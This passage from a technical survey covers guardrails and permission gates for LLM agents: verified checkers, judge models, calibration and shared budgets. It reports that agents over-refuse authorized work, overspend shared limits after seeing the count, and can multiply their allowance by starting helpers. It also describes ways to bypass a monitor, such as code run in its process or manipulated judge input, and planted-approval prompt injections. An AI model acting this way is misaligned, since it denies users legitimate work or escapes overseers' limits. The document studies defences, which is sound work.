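The office looks for a conflict by asking the solver for a payment that matches both rules. The solver might return $60 at 18:00, and the office then has to decide which rule takes precedence. The office looks for a gap by asking for a payment that matches neither. One answer is $101 at 9:00, which Progent's default would block and Agentao's might allow. If the solver proves that no such payment exists, the proof covers every possible amount and time, which testing could not do.

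Progent's comparison of old and new policies uses the same method. *Agenra* also cites Zelkova, which analyzes AWS access policies, and Margrave, which computes the differences between two versions of a policy.

Analyzing one call at a time misses anything that builds up over several calls. The Agenra system therefore includes an analyzer that translates a restricted version of its monitor into formulas for Z3, an SMT solver. The user supplies a finite list of possible calls, arguments and outcomes, and Z3 searches for a forbidden sequence of each length up to a chosen bound. A timeout is inconclusive, but if Z3 proves that no such sequence exists, the rules are safe up to that bound, provided that the list covers everything the real tools can do.

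A bound on sequence length is a real restriction, because the number of sequences grows very quickly with length. Agenra's other analyzer explores sequences directly. On a small task with six tools, it took 0.8 seconds to search all sequences of up to six events and 154 seconds to search those of up to eight.

### LeanGuard: proving that the checker follows the rules

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote both their rules and their checker in Lean 4, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs. Their system, LeanGuard, treats every call the agent proposes as untrusted. For each one, it takes a snapshot of the relevant records, such as the customer's orders, and combines it with its own log of earlier events. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so a planted note claiming that "the customer has approved" has no effect.

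LeanGuard has three kinds of rules. A permit places a call in an authorized class, a requirement adds a condition that the call must meet, and a forbid blocks the call outright. The system allows a call exactly when:

(at least one applicable permit holds) and (every applicable requirement holds) and (no applicable forbid holds) and (no evaluation error occurred)

For the office, a permit could cover payments to known vendors, and a requirement could be that the user has confirmed the exact payment. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to the arguments and the state of the records that the user saw, so approval for a $60 keyboard can't authorize a $90 one. It also accepts each confirmation only once.

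The condition on errors keeps missing data from causing a call to be allowed. For example, a rule may require that the recipient is not on a list of blocked accounts. If the list fails to load, a checker that ignores the failure might find no match and accept the recipient. LeanGuard treats missing data as an error and denies the call.

Rules can also use three operators to refer to the past, for example to require that the agent looked at an order before changing it. "Previous" concerns the last relevant event, "once" requires that something happened earlier, and "since" requires that a condition has held continuously from some earlier event. Sankar and colleagues gave these operators a separate mathematical definition and proved that the checker's answer matches it for every possible history. Lean verifies the proof once, when the policy is built, so the system doesn't need to construct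 a new proof for each call.

LeanGuard also records an allowed call as a reservation before the tool runs. If the outcome is unknown, for example after a timeout, the reservation remains and any quota it used still counts as used. A rule that permits one purchase would then block a second attempt, even though the first may have failed.

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company, each with a written policy. They translated the parts of these policies that concern tool calls into 45 rules and ran five Qwen models on 278 tasks each. In one version, LeanGuard told the agent only that it had refused the call. In the other, it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The comparison included Progent and ToolSafe, a system that uses a trained model to check individual calls:

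| Guard | Runs in which a forbidden call took effect | Tasks completed | Runs flagged by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 72.7% | 9.7% |
| ToolSafe | 1.6% | 71.6% | not reported |
| Progent | 2.6% | 66.9% | not reported |
| LeanGuard, refusal only | 0.0% | 68.9% | 5.6% |
| LeanGuard with feedback | 0.0% | 70.9% | 6.5% |

Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the zeros hold by construction. They define a forbidden call as one that LeanGuard's rules deny, and LeanGuard runs only the calls its rules allow. The 2.0% figure without a guard is more informative. It represents at least 33 forbidden calls, and it is a lower bound because the replay could not check whether customers had consented.

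The average drop in task completion is fairly small. With feedback it is 1.8 percentage points, which is not statistically significant, and without feedback it is 3.8 points, which is significant. The drop is larger in the shop tasks, where success with feedback fell from 73.9% to 66.0%.

Progent's result is probably due to the kinds of rules involved. Most of the forbidden calls it allowed broke rules about the state of the records or about earlier events, such as the rule that the agent must identify the customer before changing a phone line. Conditions on the current call's arguments alone can't express such rules.

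The judge, a language model that looked for breaches of the original written policy, still flagged 88 runs under LeanGuard with feedback. Some flags were mistakes, since the judge did not see all of LeanGuard's evidence. Others revealed requirements missing from the formal rules, including a limit on the total data a customer could add to a phone plan. In a few cases the evidence of consent was wrong, as when a recorded approval omitted the customer's payment limit. Lean's proofs can't detect these errors because the proofs show only that the checker follows the rules it was given.

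Strict rules can also prevent an agent from doing most of its ordinary tasks. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read but not to write. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the phone company tasks, which rarely need writes, success on ordinary tasks stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The attacks that still succeeded caused harm through the agent's messages to the user, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover.

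Because the rules are Lean programs, Lean can also search for a corrected call and prove that the rules allow it. If an agent has spent 60 of 100 units and requests 70 more, Lean can propose 40 if the task permits a smaller amount. In a replay of refused calls, the search found a provably acceptable change for 88 of the 252 calls whose arguments were at fault, typically in 2 milliseconds. The agents were not shown these suggestions in the tests, so the effect on task success is unknown.

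### Agenra: permissions that calls use up

Like LeanGuard, *Agenra* uses Lean to verify the program that makes the live decisions. Its policy language focuses on permissions with a limited number of uses. In the paper's main example, an agent has to send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. A simplified version of the rules is:

```
target = address returned by the designated directory lookup
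user's permissions:   send to target, quota 1
application's limit:  send to target, quota 1
```

Nobody knows Alice's address when the task starts, so the rules specify which lookup can supply it, and Agenra won't accept an address from a planted email instead. If a later lookup returns a different address, Agenra rejects both for the rest of the task. Another rule can require that the message body came from the tool that removes confidential fields.

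Agenra charges a call in two stages, which the paper calls prepare and commit:

1. It lists the call's effects. An email to two recipients counts as two effects.
2. For each effect, it searches the user's permissions in order and tentatively takes one use from the first match with capacity left. It does the same with the application's list.
3. If either list fails to cover any effect, it discards all the tentative charges and refuses the call.
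4. If the other checks also pass, it makes the charges permanent and only then runs the tool.

A failed call still counts against the limit, because the tool may have had an effect before it reported the failure. This is safe but strict. For example, an agent allowed to send one email uses up that permission even if a network error stops the email.

Like ToolFence's counts, these quotas limit uses within one task and don't track dollars spent across tasks. The office could keep a task's spending within $100 by allowing two payments of at most $50 each, but then the agent couldn't buy a $60 keyboard.

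The Lean proofs cover how Agenra selects permissions, accepts lookup results, uses up approvals and traces the origin of an argument. They assume that calls run one at a time, which the software enforces with a lock. Proofs for overlapping calls would need an additional condition, such as policy-state serializability, which roughly means that concurrent decisions must match those made by running the calls one at a time in some order.

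In tests with fixed attacks, an unguarded Qwen agent sent the private report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra and a simple guard that the researchers wrote by hand each reduced this to zero, so the experiment doesn't show that verification stops more attacks than a handwritten guard. A proof has the advantage of also covering sequences that nobody tested.

Permissions that calls use up also make policies hard to change. Suppose an agent may delete file B once under its first permission and file A once under its second. It can delete A and then B. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. When the agent deletes A, Agenra now uses up the first permission, because it is the first match. Only the permission for A remains, so the agent can't delete B. The new policy also lets the agent delete A twice. Comparing the policies one call at a time would miss the lost workflow, because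 the new policy still allows every call that the old one allowed at the start.

Choosing the permission more cleverly can't always prevent this. Suppose one permission covers deleting A or B, another covers deleting A or C, and the agent first asks to delete A. If the system uses up the first permission, a later request to delete B fails, and if it uses up the second, a later request to delete C fails. No fixed method can choose correctly in both cases without knowing which request comes next.

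Agenra therefore tests whether every charge that succeeded under the old policy has a matching charge that succeeds under the new one, whatever calls came before. In a set of 51 policy changes, it approved all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. The researchers wrote these changes themselves, so this result may not hold for changes made while maintaining a real system. A change that passes the test may also still be unsafe. For example, raising the quota for sending the report from one to two preserves every workflow, but it allows a second email that the user may not have wanted.

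### Whether tools match their models

Neither system proves that a tool does only what its declaration states. In one *Agenra* experiment, the researchers registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it had, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. Similarly, Agenra can verify that a message came from the tool that removes confidential fields, but not that the tool removed all of them.

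A team could in principle verify the code of its own tools, but it usually can't do this for a vendor's service. Sankar and colleagues relied on people to review descriptions of 199 tools. LeanGuard refused any call whose effect it couldn't determine, which stopped 5,792 calls on DTap. Almost half were general shell commands, which can do nearly anything, and others included stock orders without a stated price. Refusing such calls protects a limit from unknown charges, but it rules out some of the most useful tools.

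A model can also be wrong by being too strict. *Agenra* models a real change to Dyad, an open-source app builder, that raised the quota of free messages from five to ten. Dyad returns a message to the user's quota if sending fails, but *Agenra*'s model still counts the failed message. The model would therefore refuse some messages that Dyad allows.

### Whether every effect reaches the checker

The proofs for both systems assume complete mediation. Agenra protects the boundary between the agent and the monitor inside a single Python process, which does not isolate the monitor from arbitrary Python code. An agent that could run its own code in that process might be able to bypass the monitor.

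Ordinary integration errors can have the same effect. Some agent frameworks call the checker through a callback, a function that the framework runs before each tool call. If the checker refuses a payment but the framework logs the refusal and runs the tool anyway, the payment still goes through.

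## Checks that rely on a model's judgement

Suppose the office's agent also emails vendors, and the office adds the rule "never send personal data outside the company". The agent then tells Keyboard Co that the keyboard is for Maria, who is working from home after back surgery. No field in the call marks this as health information, and a list of forbidden words would miss many such sentences and block many harmless ones. It is just as hard to compute from a payment's arguments whether it "serves the user's request". A permission layer needs a judge model for these conditions. The judge reads the proposed call, usually with the conversation so far, and estimates whether it breaks the rule.

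Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each tool call for destructive actions before the call runs. When Claude Code asks users for permission instead, they approve 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, but a person who approves nearly everything may stop reading carefully.

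### Misses and false blocks

A judge typically gives each call a risk score, and the gate blocks the call if the score reaches a threshold. Two error rates describe the result:

- The miss rate β is the share of violating calls that the gate allows.
- The false-block rate α is the share of compliant calls that the gate blocks.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that each tolerated miss rate has a minimum false-block rate, and that no combination of judges using the same information can go below it.

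Accuracy, the share of all calls that a judge classifies correctly, can hide both errors. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, tested judges on 1,220 tool calls from AgentDojo, of which 352 were unsafe. Their published figures imply the following error rates:

| Judge | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.7% | 0.0% | 62.2% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 60.9% | 2.8% | 53.8% |
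| Qwen3Guard-8B | 70.6% | 98.3% | 1.5% |
| TS-Guard (ToolSafe's own judge) | 91.7% | 10.5% | 7.4% |

Qwen3Guard, a text-moderation model, allowed almost every unsafe call. It still had higher accuracy than GPT-4o because most of the calls were safe. GPT-4o caught every unsafe call but would have blocked most of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues found that planted instructions anywhere in the history led several judges to flag harmless calls too.

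A judge's error rates also depend on the type of violation it checks for. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), one judge reviewed agents' responses after the fact. It missed 1 of 62 confidentiality violations and 9 of 64 authorization violations, but raised 95 false alarms about confidentiality and 26 about authorization.

A judge's false-positive rate can also depend on which agent did the work. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), GPT-6 Sol's false-positive rate when judging finished coding work ranged from 9.4% to 57.6% across eight agent configurations. An office that changes its agent should probably measure its judge's error rate again.

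### How misses add up

Even a good judge becomes unreliable over a long episode, meaning one run of the agent on a task. Suppose an episode has H calls, each call violates the rule with probability q, and the judge misses a share β of violations. The chance that a given call is an undetected violation is qβ. If calls and errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is:

1 − (1 − qβ)^H

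If each call independently has a 10% chance of being a violation (q = 0.1) and the judge misses 5% of violations (β = 0.05), the chance that at least one violation gets through is about 22% over 50 calls (H = 50) and about 63% over 200.

The result depends heavily on q, which is a property of the agent and its surroundings. *Measuring the Permission Gate* reports Anthropic's figures for auto mode, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-block rate. At that miss rate, a 50-call episode has about a 0.8% chance of at least one miss if one call in a thousand violates the rule, and about a 58% chance if one in ten does. Fifty compliant calls would have about an 18% chance of at least one false block. The paper also reports an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the miss rate was much higher than Anthropic's figure, partly because the classifier did not monitor file edits.

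Treating a judge's misses as independent is a strong assumption. A judge that fails to classify "back surgery" as health information will probably fail every time the phrase appears, so its misses may cluster in a few episodes.

One way to reduce the risk is to send the judge fewer calls. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a language model only for calls that its earlier checks leave undecided, although mistakes by those checks still affect the result. Another option is to add a second judge and block a call if either one flags it. If two judges each miss 5% of violations and their errors are independent, both will miss 0.25%. But Ray shows that without knowing how the errors are related, the combined miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 5%, and the combined false-block rate could be as high as the sum of the judges' individual rates.

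### Dividing the tolerated risk among calls

The office could instead start from the risk it will accept, such as a δ = 5% chance of a miss per episode. Every call uses some of this tolerance, so it works like a shared limit. Ray divides it equally, so each call has a permitted miss rate of δ/H, or 0.1% for 50 calls. The chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the chances for each call, so the total stays within 5% even if the errors are related. This is cautious because it allows for every call being a violation. If q were known to be 0.1 and the errors were independent, a miss rate of about 1% would be enough.

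To set the threshold, Ray uses conformal calibration, a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution:

1. Collect n examples of calls that violate the rule, and have the judge score them.
2. Calculate k = (n + 1)δ/H, rounded down.
3. Block any call that scores at least as high as the k-th lowest of these examples.

For a single call with a 5% tolerance and 99 examples, k is 5. A new violation is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it scores below the fifth-lowest example is at most 5%. This limit holds even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge blocks more harmless calls.

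The certificate's main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that violations in deployment are statistically interchangeable with the examples. A new agent or type of vendor could break it. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of examples and episodes, so an unlucky set of examples can produce a gate that misses more violations.

If k rounds down to zero, the gate blocks every call. This satisfies the certificate, because the gate can't miss a violation, but it is useless to the office. With a 5% tolerance and 50 calls, the office would need at least 999 examples of violations to keep k above zero.

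Ray also describes a version that calibrates on whole episodes. It counts an episode as a failure if any violation in it scores below the threshold, and it doesn't divide the tolerance by H. In principle, 19 episodes would then be enough to avoid blocking everything with a 5% tolerance. However, this version requires the stronger assumption that the example episodes are exchangeable with those in deployment.

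### How real judges performed

Ray had 23 judges score the same 132 items from AgentDojo, 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals. The items were written instructions without any history, not tool calls. The judges' AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a random violation above a random compliant item, so guessing would give 0.5. Larger models did not consistently do better.

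With a 5% target for missed violations, all 23 judges blocked everything, because calibration used half of the items at a time and that left too few violations. With a 10% target, the model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant items. With a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the uncertainty range extended to 26.4%, so it may not have met the target.

Judges sometimes perform better than this. On a separate set of 60 labeled tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter model missed 6.4% of violations at the 10% target and blocked only 3% of compliant calls.

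To judge whether a call serves the user's request, a model must also check who gave the instruction. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of cases that had the same call and instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output in the other. The 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorized case, where the instruction came from a tool's output, a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and gave both cases the same score in the other 108.

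Ray found that manipulating the text a judge model reads can raise its miss rate, so calibrating the judge on ordinary examples does not protect against an attacker.

### What the agent does after a block

Offline tests score a fixed list of calls, but in a live run, blocking one call can change the calls that follow. If the gate stops the email about Maria, one agent might remove the medical detail, while another might put the same text in a shared document.

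Ray proves with a simple example that offline data isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Two agents each make two calls, and the judge gives every call the same score. The first call is a violation with probability q. If the gate allows it, both agents make a harmless second call, so their records look identical when there is no gate. If the gate blocks it, one agent still makes a harmless second call, but the other proposes a new violation with probability p.

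To rule out any violation, the gate has to block the cooperative agent's first call and the other agent's first and second calls. The expected number of harmless calls blocked is 1 − q for the cooperative agent and (1 − q) + (1 − p) for the other. With q = 0.1 and p = 0.5, these are 0.9 and 1.4. No analysis of the judge's scores and the ungated records could reveal this difference.

Ray then ran an agent live on AgentDojo. Each setting covered 949 episodes:

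| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, higher threshold | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, lower threshold | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the office-work tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The improvement from the lighter gate was not statistically significant across the task groups.

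A paired rerun of 389 episodes showed how blocking affected later calls. 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Gemma-2-9B, which had an AUC of 0.81 offline, did not significantly reduce attacks at any of the three thresholds Ray tried online.

A gate can also help the agent change its behavior by explaining its decision. Mou and colleagues compared ending the task after a detection with returning the judge's reasons to the agent. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 56.2% of the time without a defense. Ending the task reduced this to 0.95%, and returning the reasons reduced it to 1.16%. But the agent completed 42.8% of ordinary tasks when it received the reasons, compared with 20.8% when a detection ended the task.

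The content of the feedback also affected how often attacks succeeded. In a test on ASB with a Qwen agent, the success rate was 7.0% when the agent received the judge's full analysis and 26.0% when it received only the safety rating. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes don't take the feedback into account.

### Blocking work that only looks risky

The agent itself can also make judgement errors, and may refuse a task before any gate checks a call. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) measures these errors using several versions of the same workflow, including one that looks risky but is authorized and one that looks routine but requires a forbidden action. These versions use similar tools and steps, so an agent that completes neither is probably either reacting to appearances or unable to do the workflow.

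GPT-5.5 avoided the forbidden action in 99.5% of the routine-looking tasks but completed only 28.7% of the authorized tasks that looked risky. Kimi K3 was equally safe and completed 58.7%, so GPT-5.5's low completion rate was not necessary for its level of safety. An "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.2% but avoided the forbidden action in only 66.4% of the routine-looking tasks. Language models simulated the tools and scored the runs, although human raters usually gave similar scores.

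Yang and colleagues also added GuardAgent, an external gate that writes a program to check tool calls. It raised GPT-5.5's safety rate to 99.9% but lowered completion of the risky-looking tasks to 18.2%. GuardAgent improved safety for all four models and reduced completion for three, though the drop was tiny for one of them.

Yang and colleagues got better results by training a small model to rewrite the agent's reasoning just before it chose an action. Across ten configurations, this raised completion of the risky-looking tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safety on the routine-looking ones by 5.4 points. Rewriting the reasoning can encourage an agent to continue authorized work, whereas a gate can only stop calls the agent has already proposed.

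### Predicting consequences with a language model

A shield needs a model of what happens next. For open-ended tasks nobody has an exact one, so some systems ask a language model to predict the consequences. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared agents with no predictor, agents that could consult one, and agents whose actions had to pass a check based on its predictions. In the main tests, the same model acted as both agent and predictor. On a benchmark of digital workflows, the scores out of 100 for safety and task completion were:

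| Agent model | No predictor (safety / completion) | Optional predictor | Mandatory check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

The mandatory check improved safety for all four models tested, but three of them completed less of their work. Runs with the check used 6.3 times as many tokens as runs without a predictor. Letting agents choose whether to consult the predictor had no consistent benefit.

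Results on simulated household tasks were more mixed. With the mandatory check, the share of runs that were successful and confirmed safe rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM. The other two models' shares changed by less than two percentage points. Such small changes may be noise, because GPT-5.6-Terra's share fell by 5.5 points when it was given an optional predictor but never used it.

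One problem is that the predictions are unreliable. In offline tests of seven predictors, Zhao and colleagues found that several identified far fewer risky actions when predicting more than one step ahead. Their overall accuracy could stay high because most actions were safe.

Better predictions of the next step may not be enough, however. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions with results from running each action in an isolated copy of the environment, Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs. Replacing the predictions with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.5 points but lowered task completion by 10.5. Reversing the predictions produced the highest safety score, 90.1, but a completion score of only 13.7. The safety score was probably high because an agent that gets little done has few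 opportunities to break a rule.

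## Why correct separate checks can break a shared limit

Two agents share a budget of 10 credits and have spent nothing. Each asks for 6 credits, and a separate check approves each request because 6 is less than 10. Together they spend 12, even though the rules were correct and both checks applied them correctly.

Heng states, as a general proposition, that whenever two or more agents share a budget B of at least 1, separate checks against the same initial state can approve one spend from each of two agents even though the two spends together exceed B.

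The proof takes three steps:

1. Start with nothing spent. Agent 1 spends B, which is valid because the total is then exactly B.
2. From the same starting state, agent 2 also spends B, which is valid for the same reason.
3. Together they have spent 2B, which is more than B.

More generally, suppose r credits remain and two requests ask for a and b credits. Each request passes its own check if it is no larger than r, but together they break the limit if a + b > r. The proof doesn't depend on how the agents choose what to spend, so more capable models don't change the result.

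The proposition assumes that both checks start from the same state. If the second check counts the first agent's 6 credits, it refuses the second request. A shared budget can therefore still be protected, and Heng lists several remedies, including a ledger that checks the total when a spend takes effect, separate quotas that add up to B, and locks or reservations. The proposition shows that independent checks can't rule out overspending, but it gives no estimate of how often overspending happens.

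### Which rules need coordination

Databases that keep copies of data in several places have the same problem. If every copy must consult the others before accepting a change, the system becomes slower and sometimes unavailable. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (2014) introduces a test, called invariant confluence, to determine when the copies need to consult each other.

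The test starts with two identical copies of the data that satisfy a rule. Each copy accepts changes that keep the rule true for that copy, and the system then merges both sets of changes. If the merged result always satisfies the rule, the operations are invariant-confluent and the copies don't need to coordinate. For the office's agents, the test gives these results:

| Rule | Operation | Invariant-confluent? |
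|---|---|---|
| Every payment has an invoice number | Payment | Yes, because merging leaves each payment unchanged |
| Net spending stays within $100 | Refund | Yes, because refunds only lower the total |
| Net spending stays within $100 | Payment | No, because two valid payments can add up to more than $100 |
| Only one person holds a seat | Booking | No, because two copies can each sell the last seat |

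*Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* found that many but not all common database rules pass the test, and that coordinating only where necessary can improve performance by an order of magnitude. This suggests that separate permission gates can check most rules independently but need to coordinate to enforce spending caps.

### No agent has the total

The simplest way for agents to exceed a shared budget is for each to track only its own spending. Checking the combined spending of each pair doesn't solve this. If three agents spend 4 credits each from a budget of 10, every pair has spent 8, which is within the limit, but the total is 12. Checking larger groups can fail in the same way. If eleven agents spend 1 credit each from the same budget, any ten of them are within the limit, but the total is 11.

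An obvious response is to show every agent the total. Heng tested this on the TeamBench task with a limit of 20 command runs, where teams overspent in most runs even with a live count. The full results show how far they went over:

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | Commands issued |
|---|---|---|
| No count shown | 5 of 5 | 57–72, median 70 |
| Live count shown | 4 of 5 | Median 29 |
| Runtime refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | Exactly 20 |
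| Runtime keeps 5 commands in reserve | 0 of 5 | At most 15 |
| Fixed quotas of 14 and 6 for two roles | 0 of 5 | At most 20 |

Bad timing can't explain most of this overspending. Suppose three agents obeyed the count and each had at most one command pending. At worst, all three would see a count of 19 and each issue one more command, for a total of 22. A median of 29 means the agents usually continued after they could see that the budget was used up. The experiment is therefore good evidence that information alone doesn't restrain agents, but weak evidence about how often simultaneous calls break a limit.

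A hard stop also has to count what the limit restricts. In an earlier set of 27 runs, Heng's guard counted entries in an internal ledger, but the limit applied to shell commands. Teams issued between 22 and 67 commands against a limit of 20, and the guard did not change how many runs passed.

### The total is out of date

A check can read the correct total and still approve a call that breaks the limit. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describes a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits. One agent wants to transfer 1 credit from Alice's account and another wants to transfer 1 credit from Bob's. A simple program handles each request as follows:

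1. Read the team's total.
2. Ask the policy engine whether the transfer fits.
3. Make the transfer.
4. Add the transfer to the total.

If both requests reach step 2 before either reaches step 4, the engine receives a total of 9 both times. It allows both transfers, and the team spends 11 credits. Peng calls this stale authorization, meaning the system acts on an allow decision after the state that justified it has changed.

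A program that looks only for two changes to the same account would miss the conflict, because one transfer changes Alice's balance and the other changes Bob's. The transfers conflict only because the policy reads the team's total, which both transfers change.

Human review makes the gap longer. If the first transfer goes to a reviewer when the total is 9, the second can go through while the reviewer is deciding. The first transfer fit within the budget when the reviewer received the request, but it no longer does by the time the reviewer approves it.

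In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied how often agents' tasks contain such gaps, which security researchers call time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) vulnerabilities. They built TOCTOU-Bench from the 66 ordinary AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. They examined the correct sequence of calls for each task and labeled the task vulnerable if an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call depended on it being unchanged. By this standard, 56 of the 66 tasks were potentially vulnerable.

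These labels show where something could go wrong but don't measure how often it does, and the tasks cover many kinds of data besides shared limits. Still, the labels suggest that agents routinely act on data they read earlier.

Lilienthal and Hong also tested three defenses with GPT-4o:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage vulnerable plans reduced the number of such plans from 55 to 53.
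- **An automatic monitor** looked for risky pairs of tools. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases among the correct sequences, but only 14% among the agent's own plans.
- **Combining two tools into one** removed the model's thinking time between the calls.

With all three defenses, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or about three tasks. The 12% is surprisingly low, given that people had labeled 55 of the 66 plans vulnerable. One likely reason is that this test relied on the automatic monitor. If the monitor detected 14% of the 55 vulnerable plans, it would flag about 8 of the 66 tasks, or 12%.

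The reduction in the time gap is more convincing. The average time between the two calls fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, or by 95%. To see what this could mean for a budget, suppose other agents' payments arrive at random, on average once a minute. The chance that at least one arrives during the gap is:

- about 2.9% for a gap of 1.77 seconds,
- about 0.13% for a gap of 0.08 seconds, and
- about 99% for a five-minute human review, the longest that AEGIS allows.

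Faster tools therefore make the problem rarer when decisions are automatic, but they don't help when a call has to wait for a person. Even a small chance of breaking the shared limit can matter if agents make thousands of payments.

The agent's information can also be out of date. Heng tested this in phone company tasks by changing a fact after the agent had read it. In all ten episodes with an ordinary policy check, the agent acted on the old version. The calls passed the check because they still satisfied the policy's conditions at that moment. Heng argues that an agent's proposal depends on everything that influenced the model, which can include a price it read five turns earlier.

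Old data can also cause a gate to block valid actions. In a simulation of purchasing projects, Heng checked 40,000 possible actions, of which 11,161 were valid. A gate that used the right fields but did not refresh their values accepted 5,244 invalid actions and blocked 5,580 valid ones.

### One action becomes many

A single agent making one call at a time can still break a limit by splitting an action into smaller ones. A rule that checks each transfer separately cannot distinguish the first from the five-hundredth.

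Fernandez (2026) demonstrates this in *Agent Control Protocol* with a specification for deciding whether to allow agents' actions. The protocol gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100. It approves requests that score up to 39, sends those that score from 40 to 69 for review, and refuses the rest. An ordinary transfer starts at 35, and recent similar requests add to the score.

Fernandez sent 500 transfers that were each acceptable on their own. A version of the protocol without history approved all 500. The full protocol approved only 2 without review, began escalating at about the third request, and began refusing at about the eleventh.

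This is a large improvement, but it limits bursts more than totals. In a later test, the first penalty applied once an agent had made two similar requests within five minutes. Under that rule, an agent that made two transfers and then waited could make more than 500 a day without raising its score. The protocol also counts requests here, not dollars, so the office would still need a running total of spending to enforce its $100 budget.

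### More identities get more allowance

The later test also shows what happens when several agents share the work. Fernandez had groups of up to five agents make transfers involving the same shared account. The protocol recorded each agent's history separately, so each agent got the same sequence of decisions:

| Request | Risk score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 35 | Approved |
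| Third | 50 | Sent for review |
| Fourth | 70 | Refused |

A group of N agents therefore got 2N approvals and N reviews. If the agents took turns, the first refusal came only at request 3N + 1. In a separate experiment, Fernandez found that N agents could execute 3N high-risk requests before the protocol had blocked every agent.

Fernandez emphasizes that the total grows only in proportion to the number of agents, so coordinating gives them no extra advantage. That is reassuring if agents are hard to create, but a fixed budget doesn't grow with the number of agents. Six agents can get twelve $10 transfers approved without review, for a total of $120, which breaks a $100 limit. An agent may be able to create the extra allowance itself by starting helpers with their own identities.

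The protocol could count all agents' transfers from the account together, but a wider count can block harmless work. An earlier version combined all of an agent's activity into one rate. Frequent harmless requests in one setting raised the risk score in an unrelated one, and the protocol refused calls it would otherwise have allowed. Fernandez fixed this by counting each combination of agent, type of action and resource separately. Separate counts work for detecting unusual behavior by one agent, but enforcing a shared limit requires counting every agent's use together. Fernandez leaves that to a layer above the protocol, such as a rate limit on the shared resource or a policy for a group of agents.

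### A required step can no longer be paid for

A purchase can fit the budget today and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose the office has $100 and an agent orders an imported keyboard for $60. When the keyboard arrives, the office must pay $45 in customs duty. The purchase was within the budget but left only $40, so the office must either exceed its spending limit or leave the duty unpaid.

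The problem also arises with steps unrelated to the purchase. If one agent uses all 20 of its team's command runs, another may have none left for the final test. The team stays within its command limit but can't finish the task properly.

To prevent this, a gate needs to record more than the remaining budget, because two teams with the same budget left may have different steps still to complete. Heng analyzes a simple case with a budget of B units and k required steps that don't themselves cost anything. The smallest exact monitor needs:

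(B + 1) × 2^k + 2 states

With 20 units and three required steps, there are 170 possible states. The gate can store the current state as a five-bit number for the remaining budget, one bit for each step, and a marker for whether the task has ended. If the steps cost money, the gate also needs their prices, which it may not have when the first call arrives.

### Shared credentials behave like shared budgets

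Shared credentials create the same problem even when no money is involved. Two tasks can each stay within a local limit, like the separate request limit AEGIS sets for each agent, and together exceed the rate limit of the API key they share. The provider will probably refuse the excess requests, but one of them may be urgent.

Credentials that agents pass to one another are harder to limit. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that use cryptography to prevent an agent from passing on more permission than it has. This limits which actions a credential allows, but doesn't by itself limit total use. For example, an agent with permission to spend up to $100 could give ten helpers credentials that each allow up to $100. Each credential would pass a check because none is broader than the original, but together the helpers could spend $1,000.

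A credential that covers only one particular purchase has a similar weakness if two tasks receive copies. Both copies have a valid signature, but the signature doesn't show whether the other task has already used the permission, so some component has to record when it is used.

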